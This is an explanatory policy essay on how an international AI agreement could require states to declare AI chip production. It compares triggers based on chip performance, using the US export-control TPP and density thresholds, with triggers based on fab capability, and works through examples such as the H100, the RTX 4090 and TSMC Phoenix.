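# Declaring AI chip production: chip performance thresholds or fab capability

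## What a declaration of AI chip production is

A declaration of AI chip production is a report in which a state tells the other parties to an agreement where factories on its territory make AI chips, and how many they make. The other parties then check the report. Nuclear arms control has relied on this method for decades. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how all but ten states have committed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, including material for power stations. International inspectors then take measurements at the declared sites, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance.

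No AI agreement in force requires a declaration of chip production. The idea appears in research papers and draft treaty texts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposed registering and inspecting the key production sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) listed inspections of fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, among ten ways to detect cheating. The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, and they concede that the political will for their treaty does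 not yet exist.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a wider survey led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They start from chips because a physical object is easier to control than data or algorithms. Aaron Scher co-wrote three of these four works, so their agreement on the value of watching chips is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

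### From design to finished chip

Nvidia's Blackwell, a family of processors for AI data centers, passes through several companies before anyone can use it. Nvidia designs the chips but owns no fabs, so it sends the designs to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry (a company that runs fabs to make chips for others). Scher and colleagues estimate that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Google and AMD also design AI chips.

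TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across, printing each pattern with light and etching it into the surface. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a month. Each generation of the process, or process node, has a name in nanometres (16/14, 7, 5, 3) that no longer matches any length on the chip. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run. Those plants depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

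Revenue is a blunter measure of concentration. TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to the same data in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those made on old processes, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI processors. They are also a poor guide to how many AI chips China makes. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in the quarter, largely because of consumer electronics, memory and the supporting chips in AI servers.

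High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, comes from other fabs. Three companies dominate the market. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). Their ranking can change quickly. SK hynix had 58% a quarter earlier, and 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter.

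Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM into one chip. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan. Even the Blackwell wafers it makes in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for completion, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* reported. Amkor, an American packaging company, has broken ground on a $7 billion packaging and test plant in Peoria, Arizona. Apple (2026) says it will be the plant's first and largest customer. Testing is the last step before the chip goes into a server. Machines run each chip, reject the faulty ones and grade the rest.

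A declaration therefore has to settle which step counts as production. If the wafer is made in Arizona and the chip is finished in Taiwan, the chip could be declared in both places or in neither. Scher and colleagues avoid the choice because their monitoring runs from wafer fabrication through HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. Taiwan also poses a legal difficulty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. They point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

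The number of sites is at least small. Scher and Thiergart put the facilities that fabricate new cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.

### One fab, two kinds of chip

The same fab can make processors for phones and for AI data centers. Culpium's *Apple Mobile Processors Are Now Made in America. By TSMC* reported that TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, was making the A16, the processor of the iPhone 14 Pro, on a process called N4P. Apple (2025) described itself as the factory's "first and largest customer" and expected tens of millions of chips from it that year and well over 100 million in 2026.

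Nvidia followed in October 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the first US-made Blackwell wafer in Phoenix. The chip has reached volume production, according to NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*. The Phoenix site can make both Apple's and Nvidia's chips because they use closely related processes. TSMC's 5 nm generation includes N4P and its other 4 nm variants, as well as the process used for Blackwell, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Neither Apple nor Nvidia discloses its share of the Phoenix wafers.

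In Taiwan, too, the two kinds of customer use the same processes. According to 蘇, AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026, just as stocking for the new iPhone began. That quarter, TSMC (2026) earned 33% of its wafer revenue from 5 nm and 30% from 3 nm. Across all its processes, high-performance computing brought in 66% of revenue and smartphones 22%, though high-performance computing is broader than AI and includes processors for personal computers. Memory makers also share lines between HBM and other memory. 권 reports that SK hynix moved part of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory after customers were slow to approve its newest HBM in 2026.

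The Phoenix fab shows why this distinction matters for a treaty. Before Nvidia's wafers arrived, the United States would have had little or nothing to declare there under a rule that covered only AI chips actually made. A rule that covered every fab able to make them would have applied as soon as the site's 4 nm line was running. Chemical weapons inspectors seldom face this choice. AMC Insights (2026) observes that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI processors can train medical models or cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge what the equipment can do as well as whether it is present. A fab is one step further removed from these uses, because its machines can make AI processors or other chips.

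### Trigger and content

An agreement has to specify a declaration trigger, the condition that obliges a state or a site to declare. A fab meets an output trigger if it produces chips above a performance threshold, such as the one in US export rules based on total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing rate. It meets a capability trigger if it could produce such chips, whatever it makes now.

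Once something has triggered a declaration, it might give the number of AI chips made in a period, or it might give capacity, such as the wafer starts available each month on each process. The two call for different checks. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors check output by establishing the quantity and type of chips that a fab produces. They also suggest that floor area or the number of lithography machines could set an upper bound on what the fab could produce. That bound holds even if the operator lies about present production, but it doesn't show how much the fab is making today.

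Two hypothetical fabs show how the answers combine. Each starts 20,000 wafers a month on a 5 nm process. The phone fab uses all of them for phone chips. The mixed fab uses 15,000 for phone chips and 5,000 for AI processors. Each AI wafer yields 50 good processors, and each finished AI chip contains one processor, so the mixed fab makes 250,000 AI chips a month.

| Trigger | Content | Phone fab reports | Mixed fab reports |
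|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Chips made | Nothing | 250,000 AI chips a month |
| Output | Capacity | Nothing | 20,000 wafer starts a month |
| Capability | Chips made | Its existence, and zero AI chips | 250,000 AI chips a month |
| Capability | Capacity | 20,000 wafer starts a month | 20,000 wafer starts a month |

With a capability trigger and capacity as the content, the two fabs file identical reports, and a reader could not tell which of them makes AI chips. With an output trigger, the phone fab files no report, whatever the mixed fab has to disclose. The phone fab's zero in the third row is useful because it puts the site on the list and gives inspectors a statement to test there. Under an output trigger, a fab's absence from the list implies the same zero, but the other parties may have no right to visit and confirm it. An agreement could also require fabs to declare both chips made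 and capacity, though this would expose more of a company's business.

### What a declaration is for

The choice among these combinations depends on what the parties want to learn. The most modest aim is to follow new chips to the data centers that will use them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats tracking high-end chips as the first goal of verification and describes inspectors counting them in person, which needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centers, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

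A production declaration gives a starting count to compare with later records of the chips. Suppose the mixed fab declares 250,000 AI chips for a month and the data centers register only 240,000 of them. The missing 10,000 may be in a warehouse, may have failed in test, or may have been diverted. That number is large enough to matter, because the MIRI draft would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. If each missing chip matched an H100, they would fill 625 clusters of exactly 16. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses a similar concern, which is how to confirm that nobody has assembled large quantities of chips into undeclared clusters.

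Tracking AI chips requires a count of the chips made, and the phone fab adds nothing to that count if its declaration of zero is true. The count would also miss the millions of AI chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart note that there is no central record of these chips, so a state would have to find them by other means.

A stricter agreement might cap production. Scher and colleagues propose a council, at first only the United States and China, that could limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year while leaving room to replace old ones. A cap requires totals from every producing fab in a common unit, because a state could keep the number of chips constant while making each one faster. The declaration would therefore have to give the model or performance of the chips as well as their number. It would also have to cover any fab that began making AI chips during the year, or production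 could grow outside the total.

The third purpose is to warn of breakout, when a state leaves or breaks the agreement and rapidly builds up forbidden or undeclared capacity. Scher and colleagues worry more about factories than chips, since AI chips typically last only a few years while a fab can keep supplying new ones for many. They worry most about a country that joins, builds up its own supply chain under the agreement and then withdraws. For warning of breakout, the phone fab matters at least as much as the mixed one. If it used all its 20,000 monthly wafer starts for AI processors, at the same 50 per wafer, it could make a million a month, four times as many as the mixed fab makes now.

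That figure is an upper limit, and a state might produce far fewer. A million processors also need HBM and advanced packaging, which the phone fab doesn't produce. A declaration meant to warn of breakout would therefore have to include the memory and packaging plants. An estimate based on wafer starts alone could raise an alarm about chips that nobody could finish.

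## The case for declaring chips above a performance line

An output trigger avoids that kind of false alarm because it counts only the AI chips a fab actually makes. To use one, the parties need a line that separates AI chips from all others, and the most detailed line in use comes from American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, set it in October 2022 and revised it a year later. Companies need a licence to ship chips above the line to China and a number of other countries.

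BIS wrote its performance line for licensing, not for a treaty. Treaty drafters also measure chips by performance (the MIRI draft counts clusters in H100-equivalents), but no prominent proposal argues that a state should declare a fab only once its chips pass such a line. Anyone making the case for that rule has to build it from BIS's reasons for its thresholds and from the purposes of a declaration.

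### The two measures

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it with a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks spend most of their computing time on this step. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers' data sheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply, so weighting by length puts fast, rough arithmetic and slow, precise arithmetic on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion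 operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

A modern chip contains many processing units and usually supports several bit lengths. Its TPP is the sum over all the units, calculated at the bit length that gives the highest total. BIS uses the theoretical peak speed, which it takes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature, so nobody has to run a benchmark. It also uses the speed on dense data. Many AI chips run much faster on sparse data by skipping zeros, and their makers often advertise that higher speed, but BIS doesn't count the gain.

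Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors count towards that area. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat, and the gate that controls it wraps around several sides. Researchers at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that non-planar transistors are typically made with a process of 16 nm or below. They also report that, according to a Commerce Department official, the area includes the memory caches on a logic die but excludes separate stacks of HBM.

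Calculating density therefore requires knowing which process made each die. A chip made wholly with planar transistors has an applicable area of zero and so has no density, which means only a test of TPP alone could catch it. Density also rises as the process improves, since a better process fits more computing into each square millimetre, and CSET treats it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. An output trigger that includes density thus already depends partly on fab capability.

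### The four tests

BIS sorts chips into a stricter class, 3A090.a, and a milder one, 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a class if it meets either of that class's two tests.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

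The density tests are meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power out of a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a designer takes an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 4,800, and therefore a density of 6, and splits it into three equal chips of about 267 mm², each with a TPP of 1,600. Each chip is now below 4,800 but still has a density of 6, so it falls into 3A090.a. Splitting the original into four would give each chip a TPP of 1,200, which is below every line in the table.

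BIS partly closes that gap by counting chips on the same board together. As CSET explains, a company has to calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. Four chips with a TPP of 1,200 each on one board count as 4,800.

This matters for a declaration because a fab makes dies that somebody else may join. Two dies with a TPP of 2,400 each make a package with a TPP of 4,800, though neither die reaches that figure alone. A treaty that borrowed the line would have to apply it to the finished product and then trace each die back to the fab that made it.

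### Why density replaced interconnect speed

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, used a TPP-like measure with the same threshold of 4,800 and a test of how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest, gives the threshold for that test as 600 gigabytes a second over all inputs and outputs, not counting links to volatile memory. The exchange rate matters because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links hold back the whole cluster.

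Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower links. BIS concluded that chips outside its 2022 limits could still be nearly as capable as the restricted ones for training AI models, and in October 2023 it dropped the transfer-rate test. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), presents performance density as a way to "preempt future workarounds". In one reply to public comments in the rule, BIS says the transfer-rate test stays in 3A090, but the entry itself contains no such test.

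According to CSET, BIS probably didn't just lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 because that would have caught discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to restrict. A performance density threshold excludes the older chips, since they need more silicon for the same performance. But it does little to separate new gaming chips from new data-center chips, because both may be made with the same process.

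### The exemption for chips outside data centers

A note to 3A090 exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" as long as their TPP is below 4,800. A gaming card with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 8 is exempt, while the same chip sold for data centers falls under 3A090.a. BIS said it wanted to keep the new density thresholds from catching more and more consumer chips as the technology improved.

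Above 4,800, gaming chips are no longer exempt, but the rules for them are lighter. A company selling one to China notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a full licence. CSET expects officials and lawyers to judge what a chip is for by looking for data-center features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and by reading the company's press releases and data sheets.

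The exemption would be the hardest part to carry over into a treaty. Under export law, a company that misdescribes its chip risks a penalty from a government that wants the rule to work. Under a treaty, the state that files the declaration might itself prefer the chip to count as a gaming product, and could ask the maker to market it that way. The parties could adopt the numerical thresholds without the exemption, so that a chip's specifications alone would trigger a declaration. This would bring in more gaming chips but perhaps few extra sites, since chips that dense come from advanced processes at a small number of foundries.

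### Three chips worked through

Nvidia's data sheet for the server version of the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparse data, and the dense figure is half as large, about 989 trillion. Multiplying the dense figure by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. This is the result used because it is higher than the 32-bit one, which is 2,144 (67 trillion operations times 32). The processor die measures 814 mm², all of it with non-planar transistors, so the performance density is 15,824 divided by 814, or 19.4. The H100 therefore exceeds both thresholds for 3A090.a by a factor of more than three.

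The GeForce RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card when BIS issued the 2023 rule, performs about 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. With a die of roughly 609 mm², its performance density is 8.7. It loses the exemption because its TPP is 10% above the 4,800 line. CSET lists it among the chips that need an expedited licence for China.

Apple's A16 phone processor has a dedicated AI unit that performs almost 17 trillion operations a second. Apple doesn't publish the bit length or the die area. The TPP would be 136 at 8 bits and 272 at 16 bits. Outside measurements put the die area at about 113 mm², so the density is between 1.2 and 2.4. The chip's graphics cores also count towards the TPP, but they would have to contribute more than 1,300 to lift the chip to 1,600. That is nearly five times the AI unit's higher value.

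| Chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Applicable die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 330 trillion at 16 bits | 5,285 | 609 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with lighter treatment |
| Apple A16 | 17 trillion at 8 or 16 bits | 136 to 272 | About 113 mm² | 1.2 to 2.4 | Outside 3A090 |

The missing facts about the A16 don't change which side of the line it falls on, because the H100's TPP is at least 58 times as high. The RTX 4090 is the doubtful case. Few people would call this gaming card an AI chip, but a treaty that adopted 3A090.a unchanged would count every one.

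Whether the phone chip is covered also depends on which entry a treaty uses. The same 2023 rule contains a much lower threshold in entry 3A991, which covers otherwise unlisted chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, with no weighting by bit length. The A16 performs about twice that many. If a treaty borrowed this threshold, an output trigger would cover phone processors and lose most of its advantage.

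### What speaks for an output trigger

The strongest argument for a performance trigger is that it targets the chips the parties care about. An agreement on AI development restricts large-scale training or the stock of computing power, and both depend on particular chips. BIS set its 2023 thresholds to catch chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. If the parties want to track new chips or cap their number, a performance trigger covers only the fabs whose products they need to count.

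TPP is an imperfect guide to a chip's usefulness, though. It measures peak arithmetic but not how quickly the chip can fetch data from its memory, which often limits how fast a trained model can produce output. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) capped memory bandwidth as well as TPP when it eased its review of some sales to China.

An output trigger also exempts most phone and car chips. A phone processor working at 8 bits would need to perform 200 trillion operations a second to reach a TPP of 1,600, almost twelve times the speed of the A16's AI unit. The United States would therefore not have to declare Apple's phone chips from Phoenix. Most chips in a car are simple controllers and fall even further below the line. However, a self-driving computer that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, so it would have to be declared even though it will never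 enter a data center.

A performance threshold would exempt fewer sites than chips, because a site that makes any chip above the threshold would still have to be declared. Now that the Phoenix site makes Blackwell processors, the United States would have to declare it whether the trigger were chip performance or fab capability. The performance threshold would exempt only fabs that make no AI chips, such as a plant with a 7 nm or 16/14 nm line that produces only phone or car chips.

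The argument about trade secrets is weaker. Competitors and customers would learn from a capacity declaration how many wafers a fab can start on each process, which would help them negotiate prices or plan rival plants. With an output trigger, a foundry would reveal nothing about fabs that make no AI chips. For fabs that do make them, the chip count could be more sensitive than the capacity. Since most AI chips are Nvidia designs, TSMC's monthly total would come close to revealing Nvidia's orders.

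The parties could reveal less by declaring a single total in TPP instead of a count for each chip model, and by keeping the declarations confidential. Confidentiality has a precedent in export control. When a commenter asked BIS for detailed licensing data, the agency replied that a statute requires it to withhold certain information, partly to protect companies' business secrets.

A total in TPP would also be easier to match against chips arriving in data centers. Export law already uses TPP this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, a rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for a data center that will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s.

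An earlier scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, counted whole shipments in the same way. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, one exception to the licence requirement allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 cumulative TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. Another required the exporter to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a certification in advance if a shipment exceeded 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so these figures show how officials meant to count but not how well the counting would have worked.

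In the earlier example of the mixed fab, 10,000 of the declared chips never reached a registered data center. If each equalled an H100, they would total about 158 million TPP, or about 13 times the amount that now triggers the licence requirement for remote access. But two very different sets of chips can have the same total TPP, so inspectors would also want the number of chips.

The last argument is that companies already make these calculations. Since 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) has required companies to state a chip's TPP and density, and to attach a data sheet or similar document, when they give notice of an export. The first version of the measure caused trouble because it relied on the word "operations", which BIS had not defined and the industry used inconsistently. BIS accepted the complaint and worked out the present formula with its technical advisory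 committee.

The four tests also stayed the same when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted the entry in February 2025. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) lets a foundry classify a chip using figures that an approved designer attests to, and requires some designers to supply further information for the foundry to report to BIS. A foundry therefore often has these figures on file, though their accuracy depends on the customer's honesty.

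Outsiders can also do much of the work of classifying chips. CSET classified more than 100 from the sources it linked, although it couldn't calculate the density of some because it couldn't find their die area. Parties to a treaty could check each other's declared models against published specifications in the same way. They would need inspectors mainly to verify quantities and to check chips whose makers publish little.

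Export law doesn't supply everything a treaty would need, because a licence covers a shipment, whereas a declaration covers a site over a period of time. If making a single chip above the line triggered a declaration, a fab that makes phone chips would have to declare itself after running one test batch for an AI start-up. If only the current month's production counted, a fab could leave the list whenever its AI orders paused. The parties would have to agree on a minimum quantity, perhaps in total TPP, and on how long a site stays declared after its last AI chip.

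### An American line in an international treaty

China has an obvious reason to distrust the line. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's military modernisation as the reason for the original controls, and the 2023 rule adds that US national security requires continued American leadership in technology. BIS can also change the thresholds on its own, and has issued several rules without seeking comments first. A government that adopted 3A090 by reference would be letting a foreign agency decide what it has to declare.

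The objection is strong against adopting the entry by reference, but much weaker against the formula. Multiplying operations by bit length gives the same result for Huawei and Nvidia chips with the same specifications, and the definitions of TPP and density don't refer to any country. In January 2026, BIS moved some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review but still expressed the limit in TPP, which shows that the policy can change while the measure stays the same. The treaty could include the full definitions and its own thresholds without mentioning US law.

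States have also agreed on measures of computer performance before. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, use a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. Their decisions reach national law through rules such as Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which implements controls agreed at the group's 2021 plenary and revises the American licence exception based on that measure. The precedent shows that governments including the United States and Russia can settle on a shared formula, but it has a serious limit. China is not a member, so it doesn't show that Washington and Beijing can agree on one.

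The older measure also shows why a treaty would need a way to revise its formula. Before 2006 the United States used a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance, which counted operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that such operations had become common in cheap processors and could make a machine appear up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was. Adjusted Peak Performance therefore counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips do most of their work at 16 bits or fewer, and TPP counts that arithmetic again.

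BIS could replace its interconnect test within a year because it needed nobody else's consent. Treaty parties would have to agree on each change, and any of them might refuse if a new formula covered more of its own chips. A technical body with power to adjust the definitions, subject to objection by the parties, would be faster, but each state would have less control over its obligations.

The parties would still have to bargain over the level of the line. TSMC makes most advanced AI processors, largely for American designers, so a line at 4,800 would at first put more of the reporting on the United States and Taiwan than on China. Raising it to 6,000 would exclude the RTX 4090 but still cover the H100. Lowering it to 1,600 with no density test or exemption would cover gaming chips and old data-center chips, which would bring in fabs that have no part in making the chips used for frontier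 training.

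## The case for declaring every fab that could make AI chips

A capability trigger, unlike an output trigger, applies before a fab has made its first AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes a similar principle for AI agreements in general, that a control regime should cover any place with enough capacity to break the rules. The principle was meant mainly for data centers, but it also fits a fab that makes phone processors.

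The drawback is that a treaty has to define a capable fab. A chip's peak speed is on its data sheet, but what a fab can make depends on its machines, its process recipes and its engineers' experience, all of which change over time.

### What "capable" can mean

The simplest rule would require operators to declare every fab with a qualified process at or below a named node, such as 7 nm. A process is qualified once the operator has run wafers through every step and shown that enough of the chips work. But each company chooses its own node names, and outsiders struggle to keep track of them. OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, compared the processes Samsung advertised with those recorded in two commercial databases. Below 20 nm, Samsung's website listed logic processes at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 14 nm. One database had 3, 8, 9 and 11 nm, and the other had 3, 5, 10 and 14 nm.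 A treaty would do better to base its threshold on something a laboratory can measure on a finished chip, such as the spacing of the finest metal lines, so that no company could escape it by renaming a process.

Inspectors could instead check which lithography machines a fab has. According to the OECD, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for processes of 5 nm and below, and an older technique, immersion lithography, for 40 nm and below. Immersion machines can reach 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times, as SMIC does in China. A test for EUV machines would therefore miss SMIC's 7 nm lines, while a test for immersion machines would include plants that make microcontrollers for cars.

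Other tools are no easier to classify. One commenter objected to a US export control on machines "capable of" depositing cobalt or tungsten in a certain way, pointing out that chipmakers had used tungsten deposition at 90 nm and above for more than two decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) narrowed the entry and replaced "capable of" with more exact wording in a rule on chipmaking equipment that accompanied the 2023 revision of 3A090. Treaty drafters who define a fab by its tools should expect the same argument over each machine on the list.

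The type of transistor is harder to disguise. Below 22 nm, chipmakers have generally had to replace flat transistors with non-planar ones, and a laboratory can see the difference by slicing a chip open and examining it under an electron microscope. The test is coarse, though, because 16 nm and 3 nm plants both make non-planar transistors.

The narrowest definition covers only fabs that have already made an AI chip. This removes the need to estimate a fab's potential, but the definition then works almost like an output trigger that applies permanently once a fab has met it.

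| Fab | Logic process at 7 nm or below | EUV machines | Non-planar logic transistors | Has made an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Phoenix, 4 nm, making Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same line when it made only Apple chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SMIC's 7 nm lines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| TSMC Dresden, 28/22 and 16/12 nm (under construction) | No | No | Yes | No |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first phase, 28/22 nm | No | No | No | No |
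| An SK hynix memory plant with EUV machines | No | Yes | No | No |

The EUV column is the least useful. It leaves out the Chinese lines that other parties would most want to see declared and includes a plant that makes no processors. The parties could still want the memory plant on their list, since AI chips need HBM, but it would be better to name memory as a separate category than to include it by accident.

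### How American law defines a fab

BIS has had to draw a similar boundary since 2022, because it restricts what companies may supply to Chinese fabs. Its rules define "advanced-node integrated circuits" as logic chips that have non-planar transistors or come from a process of 16/14 nm or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the denser kinds of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM. The definition does not depend on computing performance, so it includes Apple's A16, whose TPP is a small fraction of the 3A090 threshold.

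A supplier needs a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction if it knows that the buyer will use the item to develop or make chips at a facility that does advanced-node production in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If the supplier doesn't know what the facility makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. The rule depends on what a fab makes, so a plant that has the tools for 14 nm but runs only 28 nm wafers falls outside it, at least once the supplier has established this.

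The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a facility as the building where production takes place, rather than the whole campus. A company could therefore order machines for an older fab and use them on advanced wafers brought over from the building next door. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight "red flags", circumstances that should make an exporter suspicious. One is a physical link, such as a bridge, between the buyer's fab and a building that makes advanced-node chips. An exporter that finds such a link has to resolve the doubt before it ships.

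Other parts of the same package come closer to a capability test. BIS said its purpose was to impair the "capability to produce" advanced-node chips. In a companion rule, it added companies to its Entity List to impair their "current or potential" production. Foreign organisations on that list face extra licence requirements. Exporters had also asked BIS to name the fabs that make advanced-node chips, so that each supplier would not have to investigate every customer. A treaty declaration would meet the same need.

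Congress is considering a bill that would require a list of facilities making advanced chips. On April 2, 2026, House members introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). An early draft named SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT in its opening passages (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). The committee's text instead gives government agencies 90 days to identify companies in China and other "countries of concern" that are "engaged in the production of" advanced-node chips, and requires the agencies to list the facilities (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

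A June version intended for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility" to include any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips, unless the fab already exists and a foreign company owns and runs it. That exception would exclude TSMC's plant in Nanjing. The definition also covers every facility, whatever it makes, of the companies identified through a 2022 procurement law that names SMIC, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC, and every facility of a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. An old SMIC fab that makes 90 nm chips would therefore be a key facility, while an existing 16 nm fab in the same country that a foreign company owns and runs would not.

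The bill was still not law in early December 2026. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that linking it to the defence bill had made adoption much more likely (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026), and the Dutch government was lobbying to break that link. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, has since backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want included in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

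American officials have thus mostly relied on a fact that an exporter can establish, such as that a fab makes 14 nm chips, rather than a prediction that it could make them. A treaty could use the same kind of fact to decide which fabs must declare. A fab that sells any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below has shown that it runs a process on which someone could build AI processors. Inspectors could check this production against a wafer or a sales record, and because the rule would cover advanced chips of any kind, the phone fab would still have to declare. The rule would miss a fab that has installed its machines but not yet sold anything, so the treaty could also require notice of a new process when trial production begins.

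### How many fabs each line would cover

The best public count comes from the OECD's database, which reflects the industry as of September 2025. It contains 1,433 fabs, 1,326 of them in production. Only 48 can make logic chips below 20 nm. Foundries sell no logic process between 20 and 16 nm, so a threshold at 16/14 nm would in effect cover the same 48. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because the OECD left out research and pilot lines and could not assign 375 fabs to any type of chip.

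The OECD gives national figures for capacity, not the number of fabs, and counts in 20-centimetre wafers, the older standard size. Taiwan has the most capacity for logic below 20 nm, with 1.55 million wafer starts a month, followed by the United States with 0.84 million and China with 0.39 million. These equal about 690,000, 370,000 and 170,000 of today's 30-centimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The 48 fabs average 72,000 of the smaller wafers a month each, which implies a world total of about 3.5 million and a Taiwanese share of about 45%.

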